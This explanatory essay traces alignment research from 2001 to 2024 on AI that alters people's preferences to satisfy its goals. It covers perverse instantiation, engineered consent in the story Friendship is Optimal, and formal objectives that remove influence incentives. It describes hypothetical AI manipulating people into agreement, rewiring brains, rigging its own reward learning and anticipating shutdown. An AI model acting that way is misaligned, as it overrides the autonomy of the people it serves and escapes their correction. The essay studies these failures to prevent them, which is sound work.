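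Yudkowsky called *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) incomplete in 2003. In 2004 he wrote that his younger self "didn't get the theory right on his first try, not even close", though he could see in it the foundations of the extrapolation model. When he circulated his draft chapter in June 2006, he called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect their links from the 2001 text to it (quoted in Hibbard 2006). He was judging the theory as a whole, and he did not say in any of these statements that an AI may alter people without their consent.

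## 2006 to 2014: rewording the goal, and consent that the AI itself brings about

By 2012 Hibbard had accepted that a machine rewarded for people's satisfaction would change the people. Between 2008 and 2014 Yudkowsky and several other writers examined whether an AI would leave brains alone if its goal were smiles, pleasure, happiness or desire satisfaction, understood in the right sense. For each goal, they found a change to the brain that would meet it.

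### A change to the brain for every wording

In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky explained why people might wrongly think that an AI built to make them smile is safe. In ordinary life, people smile more when they are happier, so an AI that does more of whatever makes them smile would seem to make them happier. But smiles have other causes, and an AI that is good at inventing ways to reach a goal will look for the easiest. It might wire people's faces into a permanent smile. If its builders ruled that out, it might stimulate people's brains to produce whatever kind of happiness caused the widest smiles.

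He then supposed that the builders had made two large improvements. Their AI aimed at happiness in the world instead of at smiles, and some unexplained technique made its concept of happiness match the human one exactly. The AI might still rewire everyone. If people were unhappy to see this happen, that might not deter an AI that wanted them happy, because it could end their unhappiness by rewiring them too.

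Yudkowsky's own answer was a case in which a person is happier not knowing the truth. Your daughter has left on a one-way voyage to settle a region of space so distant that you will almost certainly never hear from her again. You are a little sad and very proud. Then the ship is lost with everyone aboard. An AI that values only happiness has no reason to tell you. Someone could object that your happiness is no longer "true happiness", but then the phrase just means whatever is good, and the builders still have to tell the AI what that is.

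Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, applied the same test to theories from moral philosophy. They imagined a "Golem Genie", which has enormous power, takes instructions literally and will enforce one moral theory throughout the universe. Suppose someone tells it to maximise pleasure, defined by the neuroscience of the day as a "gloss" that the hedonic hotspots add to sensations. The genie could add the gloss to everything we feel, or it could restructure our brains to add it to one experience that is easy to supply, such as lying still on the ground.

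Muehlhauser and Helm use "desire satisfaction" in the objective sense, close to preference fulfilment, in which what a person desires actually happens. They argue that even with this goal, the machine would probably do better by rewiring people to be fully satisfied while lying on the ground than by building a utopia around their present wishes. One person's wishes are often inconsistent, so no world can satisfy them all, and different people's wishes conflict. If two novelists both want the same prize, an AI can satisfy both by removing the wish from one of them. The philosopher David Chalmers had warned in 2010 against an AI ensuring that "our values are fulfilled by changing our values".

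The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this failure its usual name, *perverse instantiation*, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It occurs when an AI satisfies the criteria of its final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined that goal. A summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes his several attempts to repair a goal.

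| The goal | What meets it | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Make people smile | Paralysing their faces into a smile | Bostrom's book |
| The same, without directly interfering with the facial muscles | Constantly stimulating the part of the brain that controls those muscles | Bostrom's book |
| Make people happy | Electrodes in the pleasure centres, on a permanent "bliss loop" | Bostrom's book |
| Maximise pleasure | Adding pleasure to every sensation, or to one that is easy to supply | Muehlhauser and Helm |
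| Satisfy people's desires | Leaving people only with desires that are easy to satisfy | Muehlhauser and Helm |

These are thought experiments, and Muehlhauser and Helm admit that nobody can predict exactly what such a machine would do. They show that a change to the body or brain would meet each goal. Whether an AI would choose that change depends on what else it can do and how much effort and resources each option would take. A weak AI would have to please people in the familiar ways, so it could seem to work properly, as Yudkowsky had already warned Hibbard. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on these failures, notes that people would not get a second try.

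### Knowing is not caring

A reader could object to all these examples that an AI able to redesign a human brain would surely understand that nobody who asked for happiness meant electrodes, and that an AI that misread the request so badly would be too stupid to be dangerous.

Bostrom accepted that the AI might understand perfectly well what its programmers meant. But its final goal is to make us happy, not to do what they meant when they wrote the code. Knowing what they meant would still be useful to the AI, for instance in predicting when they would try to switch it off. Similarly, we know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and we use contraception anyway. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) had already defended the general claim, called the *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, with some caveats.

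A builder could respond by instructing the AI to "do what I mean", where "I" refers to the programmers. In *Happiness maximizer*, Yudkowsky describes how people reach this instruction after first proposing smiley faces as the goal, then pleasure, then happiness, then "true happiness". At each step, it becomes harder to say that the AI should "just" do it. Someone has to write the goal before the AI is clever enough to help, because a finished superintelligence cannot advise on how to program its own predecessor.

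What a person means is also a state of her brain. If an AI's goal is to do what the novelist means by "help me to be content", it can succeed by changing her until she means something easier to achieve. To prevent this, the goal would have to refer to what she meant when she made the request. That is a sensible fix for a single instruction, but it gives the AI no way to tell a genuine change of mind from one it caused.

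The programmers' meaning may not be definite either. Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, asks what "intention" means in Bostrom's definition, and what the programmers meant when they told an AI to make people smile. If they never thought about electrodes, they had no intention regarding them, and we have to ask what they would have said. That is easy to answer for electrodes, but much harder for a mild adjustment that leaves a severe perfectionist more cheerful about her drafts.

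Language models have changed part of this argument. They learn much of what people mean by "happiness" from text before anyone trains them to pursue a goal, so an AI may understand the word while people can still correct it. Builders could then try to make that concept the AI's goal. *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* explains that even if builders reward an AI for making people happy and separately teach it what people mean by the word, the goal it ends up with may differ wildly from that meaning in unusual cases. Altering a brain to produce contentment is such a case, and few training examples will contain it. An AI may therefore still know what people mean by happiness without caring about it, though how often this happens in trained systems is a question for experiment.

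### What a consent rule makes worth doing

A consent veto would limit how an AI may pursue any of these goals. Muehlhauser and Helm were sceptical of rules in general for very powerful machines. If programmers add a rule outside the AI's goals, the AI will treat it as an obstacle, and could delete the rule's code or build a second machine without it. If they put the rule inside the goals, they have to define words such as "harm" and "human", which is as hard as defining pleasure.

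Yudkowsky's 2001 proposal made respect for consent one of the AI's goals. An AI that values consent for its own sake has no reason to delete the requirement. But consent is still hard to define. An AI can also bring about agreement, just as it can bring about happiness, and Muehlhauser and Helm did not discuss this problem.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that ordinary help would give the novelist 70 units of satisfaction and that altering her brain would give her 100. Without a veto, the AI gains 30 by altering her. With a veto, it needs her agreement. If trying to win her over costs *k* units and succeeds with probability *p*, the AI can expect

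*100p + 70(1 − p) − k = 70 + 30p − k*

The attempt is worth making whenever *30p* is greater than *k*. When *k* is 3, any chance of success above one in ten is enough. The veto protects her if she keeps saying no, but it also makes her "yes" valuable to the AI. *Engineered consent* is agreement a person gives because the party seeking it influenced them to.

Doctors also want their patients' agreement, and bioethics has worked out when that agreement counts. The standard work is Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. The usual conditions are disclosure, understanding, competence and voluntariness. A surgeon must tell the patient about the operation, its risks and the alternatives. The patient must understand this, be capable of making the decision, and make it free of coercion and manipulation. An AI that had to meet these conditions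 would need more than a "yes" from the novelist.

### A story in which the AI has to ask

*Friendship is Optimal*, which a writer called Iceman published online in 2012, is about an AI bound by a much looser rule. According to TV Tropes, a wiki about fiction, a programmer named Hanna builds CelestAI to run an online game based on the *My Little Pony* cartoons, and its only drive is to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI discovers how to move a human mind into the game permanently, though the person loses their body. It may not coerce anyone into this, and it needs the person's spoken or written agreement for the move and for later changes to the mind.

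| Condition in bioethics | What CelestAI's rule requires |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | None. One character learns only after his move that CelestAI could have made him enjoy his new life. |
| Understanding | None. The right words count however little the person grasps of what will follow. |
| Competence | None. Agreement from someone who is drunk is good enough. |
| Voluntariness | No coercion, as CelestAI's program defines it. Manipulating events until the person agrees is allowed. |

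Lars, who has made money from the game but finds it too girly to play, is the character who learns too late. CelestAI serves him a virtual beer that leaves him drunk after one glass, and the story hints that CelestAI put alcohol straight into his blood. He agrees to move. He spends a miserable month as a pony before finding out that CelestAI can change his mind so that he enjoys being one. He would have refused had he known this at the start, so he asks why CelestAI did not arrange for him to come to want the change. CelestAI only stares at him, and he realises that it did exactly that. He asks for the change and gets it.

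According to TV Tropes, the person must also want such a change at a fundamental level. Lars probably does by the end of his month. A test of sincerity would not have helped him, because CelestAI had influenced what he sincerely wanted.

The rule does constrain CelestAI somewhat. Everyone else has agreed to move, but the last man on Earth refuses, and CelestAI lets him die a human being before it begins to take the planet apart for material. *MLP*, an essay about the cartoon and its fans, reports that readers split fairly evenly between those who thought the story described a utopia and those who found it a horrifying dystopia. Nearly everyone in the story gets what they now want, and people who disagree about the experience machine would probably disagree about this world too.

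Fiction can make an AI as persuasive as the plot needs. *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023) adds that no system people have built resembles CelestAI, since none has a traditional utility function, a single formula to maximise. That is a good reason not to treat the story as a forecast. But the gap in the rule doesn't depend on such a formula. Anyone who benefits when people agree, such as a salesman, has a reason to get them to agree.

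### Getting to yes without breaking the conditions

A better-drafted rule would have forbidden the drink and required CelestAI to tell Lars everything beforehand. Suppose the novelist's AI must meet all four conditions from bioethics, but can predict how she would react to ten thousand versions of the same conversation. It picks one in which she agrees to the alteration. It tells her nothing false and leaves out nothing important. She is sober and understands it all, and nobody has threatened her.

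Her agreement would then be very weak evidence that the alteration would suit her. If the AI could get a "yes" from 99 in 100 people whom the alteration would suit and from 98 in 100 whom it would not, her "yes" would raise the probability that it would suit her from, say, 50 percent to about 50.3 percent. A patient's consent to a doctor is better evidence because doctors are less persuasive and some patients refuse.

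One may answer that consent is an exercise of authority rather than evidence, because a person's brain is her own and she is entitled to make a bad decision about it after hearing true arguments. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), treat persuasion by reasons as compatible with a voluntary choice, unlike coercion. But they had in mind a speaker who offers reasons and leaves the listener to weigh them. The AI has chosen its reasons for their known effect, so the result was settled before she weighed them. Human advocates also choose reasons for their effect, though with less power to persuade, and it is hard to say how strong that power must be before her authority becomes a formality. In 2012 such persuasive power in an AI was conjecture, but since 2020 researchers have measured how well AI systems persuade.

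An AI can sometimes get consent more easily by changing a person's alternatives than by changing their mind. Medical ethics accepts some desperate choices as valid. A man who agrees to surgery because he will otherwise die has given proper consent, since the surgeon did not cause the disease. If the surgeon had poisoned him in order to sell him the operation, we would judge the agreement differently. Whether consent is voluntary therefore depends partly on who made the alternative so bad, which may be hard to establish when an AI influences most of what happens to people. For example, an AI could stop helping the novelist with her drafts and wait for bad reviews to make refusal harder. It is unclear whether that would be pressure or only the withdrawal of a favour.

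In one version in the story, nobody pressures anyone. People whose work keeps society running move into the game for their own reasons, and life outside gets worse for those who remain, which makes leaving more attractive to them. Each person's agreement will pass a rule that checks it separately, even if CelestAI foresaw the whole sequence.

### Approval after the change

An AI could also act without asking and rely on the person being glad afterwards. Philosophers had already discussed this idea at length in connection with *paternalism*, interfering with people for their own good. In 1972, Gerald Dworkin compared a parent's restrictions to a wager that the child will later see the point of them. Rosemary Carter's "Justifying Paternalism" (1977) argued that consent given after an interference can justify it, and that a disposition to give such consent can too. In 1975, the psychiatrist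 Alan Stone had proposed a similar justification, later known as the "thank you" theory, for committing people to hospital against their will.

Later approval seems to justify some interference. If I pull you back from a rotten bridge and you thank me when you see the planks, it would be odd to complain that I didn't ask first. Donald VanDeVeer replied to Carter in 1979, and the standard counterexample in the debate is brainwashing. A person brainwashed into approving of the brainwashing approves sincerely, just as the altered novelist will certainly say that she is glad, but few people would accept the brainwashed person's approval as a justification. If it were one, the most thorough interference would also be the best justified, because it would leave the least of the person who might object.

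A defender of subsequent consent can exclude approval that the interference itself caused, but this rule excludes too much. A woman who learned to read as a child approves of her lessons partly because of how they changed her, and a patient who recovers from depression may approve of the treatment because the depression has lifted. A narrower rule would consider how the approval came about. When you see the rotten planks, you learn something that counts in favour of my action by standards you already had. The brainwashed person approves without learning anything like that, because her standards have changed to fit what someone did to her.

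In Dworkin's comparison with a wager, parents can lose the bet, because some children grow up to resent what their parents did. Some patients also leave hospital still angry about being sent there. Approval from a child or patient means something because they might have withheld it. But an AI that controls the change also controls the person's reaction to it, so it risks nothing by promising to abide by that reaction.

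Later approval is weak evidence even when nobody has tampered with the brain. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. In some trials, the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs before asking for the explanation. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. People who can justify a choice they didn't make would presumably also find reasons to approve of a change to their own preferences.

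The AI could offer the novelist a trial by making her content for a month, changing her back and then asking whether she wanted the change for good. Her unaltered self would then decide, knowing what she was choosing. But at the end of the month the contented novelist may refuse to be changed back, and the consent veto, which was meant to protect minds from unwanted alteration, would preserve the alteration. To avoid this, she would have to agree to the return in advance and make it binding on her later self, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. The AI would then have to override her present refusal, which the veto was supposed to prevent.

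### What counts as consent, and who has to give it

Bostrom's series of repairs for smiles can be repeated for consent. If consent is the word "yes", an AI can stimulate the muscles that produce it. If its builders rule out stimulating the muscles, it can act on the part of the brain that controls speech. If they require a wish to say "yes", it can create the wish. Requiring an informed wish helps only if the builders can define "informed" in a way that covers methods of influence nobody has thought of yet. CelestAI never breaks its rule about coercion. When Lars complains that it has coerced people indirectly, it answers that this is not coercion by the definition in its program.

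A company that profits from people's agreement has a motive to define consent broadly. But an AI trained on examples might also end up with a loose concept of consent that nobody chose. If its examples all show people signing forms, it may just learn to recognize signatures.

The word "person" causes as much trouble. CelestAI offers one alien species a place in the game because the species meets its programmed definition of a human, and destroys other life that does not. It also designs most of the game's inhabitants to suit the human players they live among. One of them, Butterscotch, starts as an ordinary game character and is already a lonely student's companion when CelestAI gives her a mind of her own. The consent rule does not apply to this change because there was nobody to ask beforehand.

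Douglas Adams had made a joke of this in *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), where diners meet an animal bred to want to be eaten and to be able to say so. Its consent is enthusiastic and informed, but not reassuring. An AI whose goal is to satisfy people could do the same with humans. It would leave every living person alone and influence which children are born and how they grow up, so that each generation was a little easier to please than the last. After ten generations, people might be content with anything, and the AI would never have altered an adult without permission.

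Nobody can ask for a child's consent to its genes or first language, so a veto that covered these would forbid having children. In 1980, Joel Feinberg proposed a different standard, a child's "right to an open future", under which those who raise a child must leave the child able to make important choices as an adult. That would rule out breeding people for contentment, but it is a standard for what sort of person results and no longer relies on consent.

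### Every conversation changes a brain

Remembering a remark involves a physical change in the brain. A rule against all brain changes without consent would therefore forbid an AI from saying good morning. It would even forbid asking for consent, because hearing and understanding the question changes the person's brain before she can answer.

The obvious narrower rule covers only direct physical intervention, such as surgery, electrodes and drugs. It is fairly clear and would stop the crudest form of the short-circuit. But it would still let an AI do anything it can achieve by speech, including talking someone into having the surgery. An AI could get around a limit on the size of a change by making many small ones. A limit on intended changes does little about effects that an AI foresees and does not try to avoid.

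It may be hard for the rule to protect people's values while leaving their beliefs open to influence, because a new belief can change what someone values. If the AI truthfully tells the novelist that no publisher will take her book, she may stop wanting to be a writer, and it would be strange to require her consent before giving her the news. The rule could instead cover only influences that bypass a person's reasoning, but these may be present in every conversation. Muehlhauser and Helm cite experiments in which freshly baked bread, a smell too faint to notice consciously and a feeling of being clean all shifted people's moral judgements. If such effects are real, an AI can't talk to anyone in a neutral setting, and whoever writes the rule has to decide which background influences are acceptable.

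A rule about changes to the brain does not cover an AI that keeps you happy by staying silent, without acting on your brain, as in Yudkowsky's case of the lost ship. A rule that also covered withholding information would require the AI to decide what it must tell each person. Since 2021, researchers have proposed several ways to distinguish permitted from forbidden influence, but requiring consent does not by itself provide one.

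### Asking someone the AI has not influenced

One safeguard against engineered consent, missing from Yudkowsky's 2004 plan, is to use the answer of the person as she was before the AI began to influence her. This rules out consent obtained through persuasion or pressure, as well as approval given only after the change. It still allows some changes that people really want. Muehlhauser and Helm give the example of Ryan, who no longer desires his wife after a brain injury but wishes that he did. An AI that restored his desire would be following a wish that it had no part in creating.

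The drawback is that nothing she learns from the AI can count either. If the AI tells her about a safe treatment for perfectionism, her interest in it comes from the AI's influence. Her uninfluenced self could hear the facts and then decide, but somebody has to choose and present those facts, and might persuade her in doing so. After years of daily conversation with an AI, there may also be no uninfluenced person left to ask, only a prediction of what she would have said. Muehlhauser and Helm favour extrapolating people's wishes, as Yudkowsky's plan did, but they concede that nobody knows which method to use, whose values to include, or whether a machine could run the process without doing unacceptable harm.

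Independent witnesses are a more practical safeguard. Before the AI alters the novelist, several people who have had no dealings with it could interview her, and any of them could stop the procedure. If there are three witnesses and the AI has an even chance of winning over each one, its chance of winning over all three is one in eight. This makes witnesses a good protection against an AI that works on one person. They would be a poor protection against an AI that supplies a society's news and schooling, because their judgments would not be independent if it had already shaped what they all consider a reasonable request.

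A stricter proposal is to ban the AI from seeking consent, so that it could alter a person's mind only if the person raised the matter unprompted. The ban would stop the AI from pitching alterations to people, but it would also keep them ignorant of treatments they might want, as if a doctor could never mention an operation until the patient named it. It would not have saved Lars, who brought up the alteration himself after CelestAI had arranged the month of events that led him to it. As long as the AI gains something when people ask, it has a reason to create circumstances in which they will ask.

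## 2011 to 2024: formal designs meant to remove the reward for changing people

An AI that gains when a person agrees to be altered has a reason to bring about that agreement. Several computer scientists have tried to remove that reason by writing objectives with no *influence incentive*, a feature that makes changing people a way to score higher.

A small example makes their designs easier to compare. The novelist wants A, a good novel, and the AI acts in two steps. In step one, it can leave her as she is or alter her so that she wants B, a finished book of any quality. In step two, it helps her towards A or B. Helping her towards A scores 0.7 by her present preferences. Helping her towards B scores only 0.1 by her present preferences, but 1.0 by the preferences she would have after the alteration. Step one scores 0 by itself.

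A satisfaction goal rewards the AI for giving her whatever she wants at the end. The AI earns 0.7 if it leaves her alone and serves A, but 1.0 if it alters her and serves B, so it alters her.

### Judging the future by present values

Hibbard began with a different failure, in which an AI deceives itself. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had imagined a "delusion box" that lets an AI doctor its own observations so that they always show the highest reward, and they argued that a reward-seeking AI would use it. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that the AI should instead calculate its score from its learned model of the world:

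*u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z), summed over every z*

Here *h* is the history of the AI's actions and observations, *q* is the most probable model that explains them, and *z* is one possible course of events inside that model. He compared this with caring about his dogs, which he believed were resting in the kitchen although he could neither see nor hear them. He cared about the dogs themselves, not the sight of them. An AI built this way gains nothing by blinding itself, but it could still alter the novelist, because the resulting contentment would be real.

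Hibbard turned to that problem in a 2012 conference paper. It won a prize for AI safety, but Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, remarks with regret that people have since largely forgotten it. The paper divided the AI into two stages, and Hibbard (2014) works out the details in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. The first-stage AI only observes and builds a model of the world, including the people in it. It must not act, but it needs to observe how people respond to an AI's actions, so many surrogate agents interact with people in its place. Each surrogate deals with one person and never communicates with the others, so none of them can learn how to steer a whole society.

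The second-stage AI takes over the finished model and acts. It judges how good a possible future would be for the novelist by asking the simulated novelist to rate that future between 0 and 1, then averages the ratings of all the people in the model. Hibbard preferred this to asking people to write down their values because nobody can list in advance all the situations that matter.

If the AI interviews the novelist as she will be in that future, the short-circuit is still available. Hibbard illustrates it with a drawing of an AI that earns its reward by working for a man and then operates on his brain so that the reward keeps coming whether it works or not. His correction changes only which version of the person gives the rating:

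*before: score = average of u(person as she will be; her future)*

*after: score = average of u(person as she is now; her future)*

In the corrected version, the AI connects two copies of the simulation so that the novelist as she is today can explore the future world, look at whatever she likes, and score it. Hibbard compares her to a man holding a syringe who imagines his life as an addict. The man refuses the drug because he judges that life by what he cares about now.

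In the two-step example, altering her and serving B now scores 0.1, and serving A scores 0.7, so the AI serves A. Under this design, the alteration itself can also count as a harm. If the novelist as she is today meets her altered self on the tour and is appalled, she can give that future a lower score even if it contains a good novel.

The drawback is that the AI keeps using the values she had on the day it started work. If she gives up fiction for beekeeping at fifty, the AI will still try to get her a good novel. Hibbard lets the simulated parents of young children answer for them, so without later updates, the AI would still use the parents' ratings for a woman of forty who was six when it started. Anyone born later would have no say, because the average covers only people alive at the start.

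Hibbard saw that the values would need updating, and he generalised the formula so that people at a later date could do the rating. But an AI that is maximising today's values may try to block the update, since the new values would direct it towards futures that score lower by today's values. To prevent this, he proposed a further design in which the AI also models itself. The whole scheme requires a simulation of every living person good enough to interview. Hibbard admitted that the scheme is "collectivist and intrusive", which went against his somewhat libertarian instincts.

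### Learning what someone wants without steering the answer

Hibbard's AI finishes learning before it acts. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an AI that learns what to pursue while it is already acting, and can therefore influence what it learns. The paper describes a *reward function*, which assigns a number to every complete course of events, and a *learning process*, which assigns a probability to each reward function based on what has happened so far.

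Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal and pays 10 points, while medicine pays 1. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child then picks a career by picking a parent, and will ask the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *riggable*. Formally, a process is *unriggable* if the reward function the AI can expect to end up with is the same whatever it does:

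*Σ P(history | policy) × (expected reward function, given the history) = the same for every policy*

Now suppose that the parents agree, but the child does not know on what. Asking either of them reveals a fact that was settled beforehand. This process is *uninfluenceable*, which means that the world alone fixes the right reward function and the AI's history serves only as evidence about the world:

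*P(reward function | history) = Σ P(reward function | world) × P(world | history), summed over every possible world*

A satisfaction goal gives the novelist's AI a riggable process. If the AI alters her, it will certainly learn that it should serve B, and if it leaves her alone, it will certainly learn that it should serve A. It chooses whichever option gives it more reward.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The main theorem of Armstrong and colleagues is a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected rewards, defined over a large enough set of possible worlds. Suppose each parent's answer depends on a separate coin toss. The child's choice of whom to ask can change the answer but not the odds, so the process is unriggable but influenceable. To build the matching uninfluenceable process, Armstrong and colleagues assign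 an artificial goal to each world. If both parents would say "banker", the goal is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. If both would say "doctor", the two rewards switch places. If the parents would disagree, the goal is half the banker's reward plus half the doctor's. After the mother says "banker", two worlds remain equally likely, and the average of their goals is exactly the banker's reward.

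This offers less protection than it seems to, because two processes with the same expected rewards also lead to the same behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin toss and earn its reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards but not the sides, so that it earns its reward if its side loses. Each reward function remains as likely as before, so the process is unriggable. The program still makes the swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Similarly, an AI that could not change how likely each preference is might still be able to change which people hold it.

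Riggable processes can even lead an agent to choose an action that is worse by every standard it might learn. If asking the mother loses the child one point whichever career is right, the child in the riggable case still asks her and earns 9. Asking the father would have scored higher by both the banker's standard (10 against 9) and the doctor's (1 against 0). Armstrong and colleagues proved that the rewards in any riggable process can be relabelled so that it leads to such a sure loss.

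They also trained simple programs on the problem, in a grid with money in one square, a stethoscope in another and a parent at each end. In one version both parents would say "doctor", and the program had this information from the start. But until it asked, its scoring treated each career as equally likely to be right. It therefore avoided both parents and went straight to the money, which earned 4.9 points by its own scoring when the true score was −0.1. An AI that could learn of the novelist's refusal only by asking her would have the same incentive not to ask.

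Armstrong and colleagues repair a learning process by making it depend on what would have happened without the AI. In their example, an AI told to pursue the goal that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write that goal itself. If it must instead pursue the goal that someone *would* have written had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by forging the message. In the grid, a program repaired this way, with the mother's answer as its standard, collected the stethoscope at once and scored 0.9.

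In the novelist example, the repaired AI is scored by what she would have wanted in step two if it had been off during step one. She would have wanted A, so the AI serves A and scores 0.7, because altering her and serving B would score only 0.1. If she would have come to want B on her own, the AI serves B, but a design with frozen values would not. However, after ten years of living with an AI, she might have a different profession and different friends from those she would have had without it, and the AI would be serving the preferences of the woman she would have been.

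The repair also has a practical drawback. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while the AI runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal beforehand. Even for "asking a parent", they have to define "asking" and "parent".

### Ignoring gains that pass through the person

Researchers can often find an influence incentive from a diagram, without knowing any of the numbers. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) draw a situation as boxes and arrows. Each box stands for a decision the AI makes, a fact about the world, or something the AI is trying to maximise, and the arrows show what affects what. The diagram shows which facts the AI could have a reason to observe and which it could have a reason to control.

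*Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al., 2021) gives an exact rule for when an AI can have an incentive to control something. It can if, and only if, a path of arrows in the diagram runs from the AI's decision through that thing to the score. In the novelist's diagram, one such path runs through the manuscript and another through her preferences. The rule does not show which path can raise the score more, and it works only if the arrows are correct.

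Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed to keep the path through the manuscript and cut the other. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it ought to be in and easy to do harm by deliberately acting on it. People's preferences are a typical case. Their objective scores an action as though the delicate part had developed as it would have under some harmless default action:

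*path-specific score of an action = score of the action, with her preferences set to what they would have been under the default*

If the default is to leave the novelist alone, the calculation always uses her original preferences. Serving A scores 0.7 whether or not the AI alters her, while altering her and serving B scores 0.1. The AI therefore can't raise its score by altering her, but altering her doesn't lower the score either if it serves A.

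The designers can estimate the default by simulating what her preferences would have been under a policy they trust, assuming a rule for how such preferences usually develop, or holding her current preferences fixed. Farquhar and colleagues consider simulation the soundest method where it is possible. They also show that several earlier proposals, including frozen models of people's preferences and a form of the envelope, are special cases of their own.

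Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the path-specific design with an AI that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path 10, but a person is standing on the short one. An ordinary AI pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific AI scores its options as though the person had stayed put, so it takes the long path. The researchers then made the path-specific AI take a random action one time in ten. When a random action pushed the person into the river, the AI went on to take the short path.

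They regard this as sensible, since the AI should respond to the world as it finds it. It is more worrying with people's minds, because any change the AI has already caused becomes part of the starting point for its next decision. If the AI altered the novelist by accident in step one, it would serve B in step two and have no reason to undo the damage, whereas Hibbard's AI would go on serving A.

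Side effects are the larger problem. Suppose the AI finds another way to serve A, a relentless programme of overnight revisions that produces a slightly better book and scores 0.72 but destroys the novelist's interest in writing. The path-specific AI chooses it for the extra 0.02, because in its calculation her preferences have not changed. Hibbard's formula could do better here, because the novelist as she is today would see that she had lost interest in writing and could rate that future lower.

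Farquhar and colleagues say their design is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions taken for other purposes are unlikely to harm it. They compare something both delicate and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already encounter many influences. But they also describe a user for whom the most interesting content would also be radicalising. In their simulation of a recommender system, even random recommendations shifted people's tastes. They do not know how to prove that something is stable, and I see no reason to assume that a novelist's love of her work would be.

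The design also depends on a correct diagram. Suppose the AI's score comes from the novelist's ratings, and the designers mark her preferences as delicate but forget her mood. A pill that cheers her up might then raise her rating of the same manuscript from 0.7 to 0.9 through a path the designers have not cut. Experiments cannot measure path-specific effects over more than one step without further assumptions, so the designers have to rely on simulation. They also have to decide which parts of a person are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

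*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between removing an incentive and hiding it. Designers can remove an incentive by limiting what the AI can do to people, or perhaps by penalising influence heavily. They can hide one by having the AI plan with an inaccurate causal model in which its outputs do not affect certain parts of a person. The path-specific objective hides the incentive, because altering the novelist would still raise her satisfaction but the AI's calculation leaves that effect out.

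### Eight ways to score a changing person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines whether any objective handles changing preferences well. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent acts, the world moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. To this it adds the person's "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change this state, and each cognitive state has its own reward function.

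In this model, an objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that best achieves it makes the person's cognitive state develop differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing. This definition is broader than the rule for diagrams because it also covers changes the AI causes while pursuing something else.

The simplest case in Carroll and colleagues' work is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but once converted, he rates each further showing at +100. An AI that maximizes the sum of his ratings, each counted as he gives it, will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because the later ratings outweigh the first. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, and the two-step example shows how they differ.

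| Objective | Preferences that count | Choice for the novelist | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each step | Alters her and serves B | Often rewards influence |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Alters her and serves B | Ignores any earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Serves A | Can lock her values in |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | Serves A | Cannot help her improve on them |
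| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each step, but the AI may not change how they develop | Leaves her alone and serves A | May permit little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, ignoring all later steps | Gains nothing by altering her in step one | Misses long-term harm and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Those the designers consider correct | Serves A if they pick her present ones | Somebody has to pick |
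| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Depends on how she would fare without the AI | Often permits only inaction |

Going by her initial preferences does not always stop the AI from changing her, although it looks safe in the table. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that follows his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though the change turns him into someone who is miserable as a poet. The same objection applies to Hibbard's design if the person doing the rating cares more about the poems than about his later misery.

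A person's initial preferences may also be bad. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep him that way and convert him back if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues note that retraining the AI periodically may not help, because Bob will ask for the same thing again.

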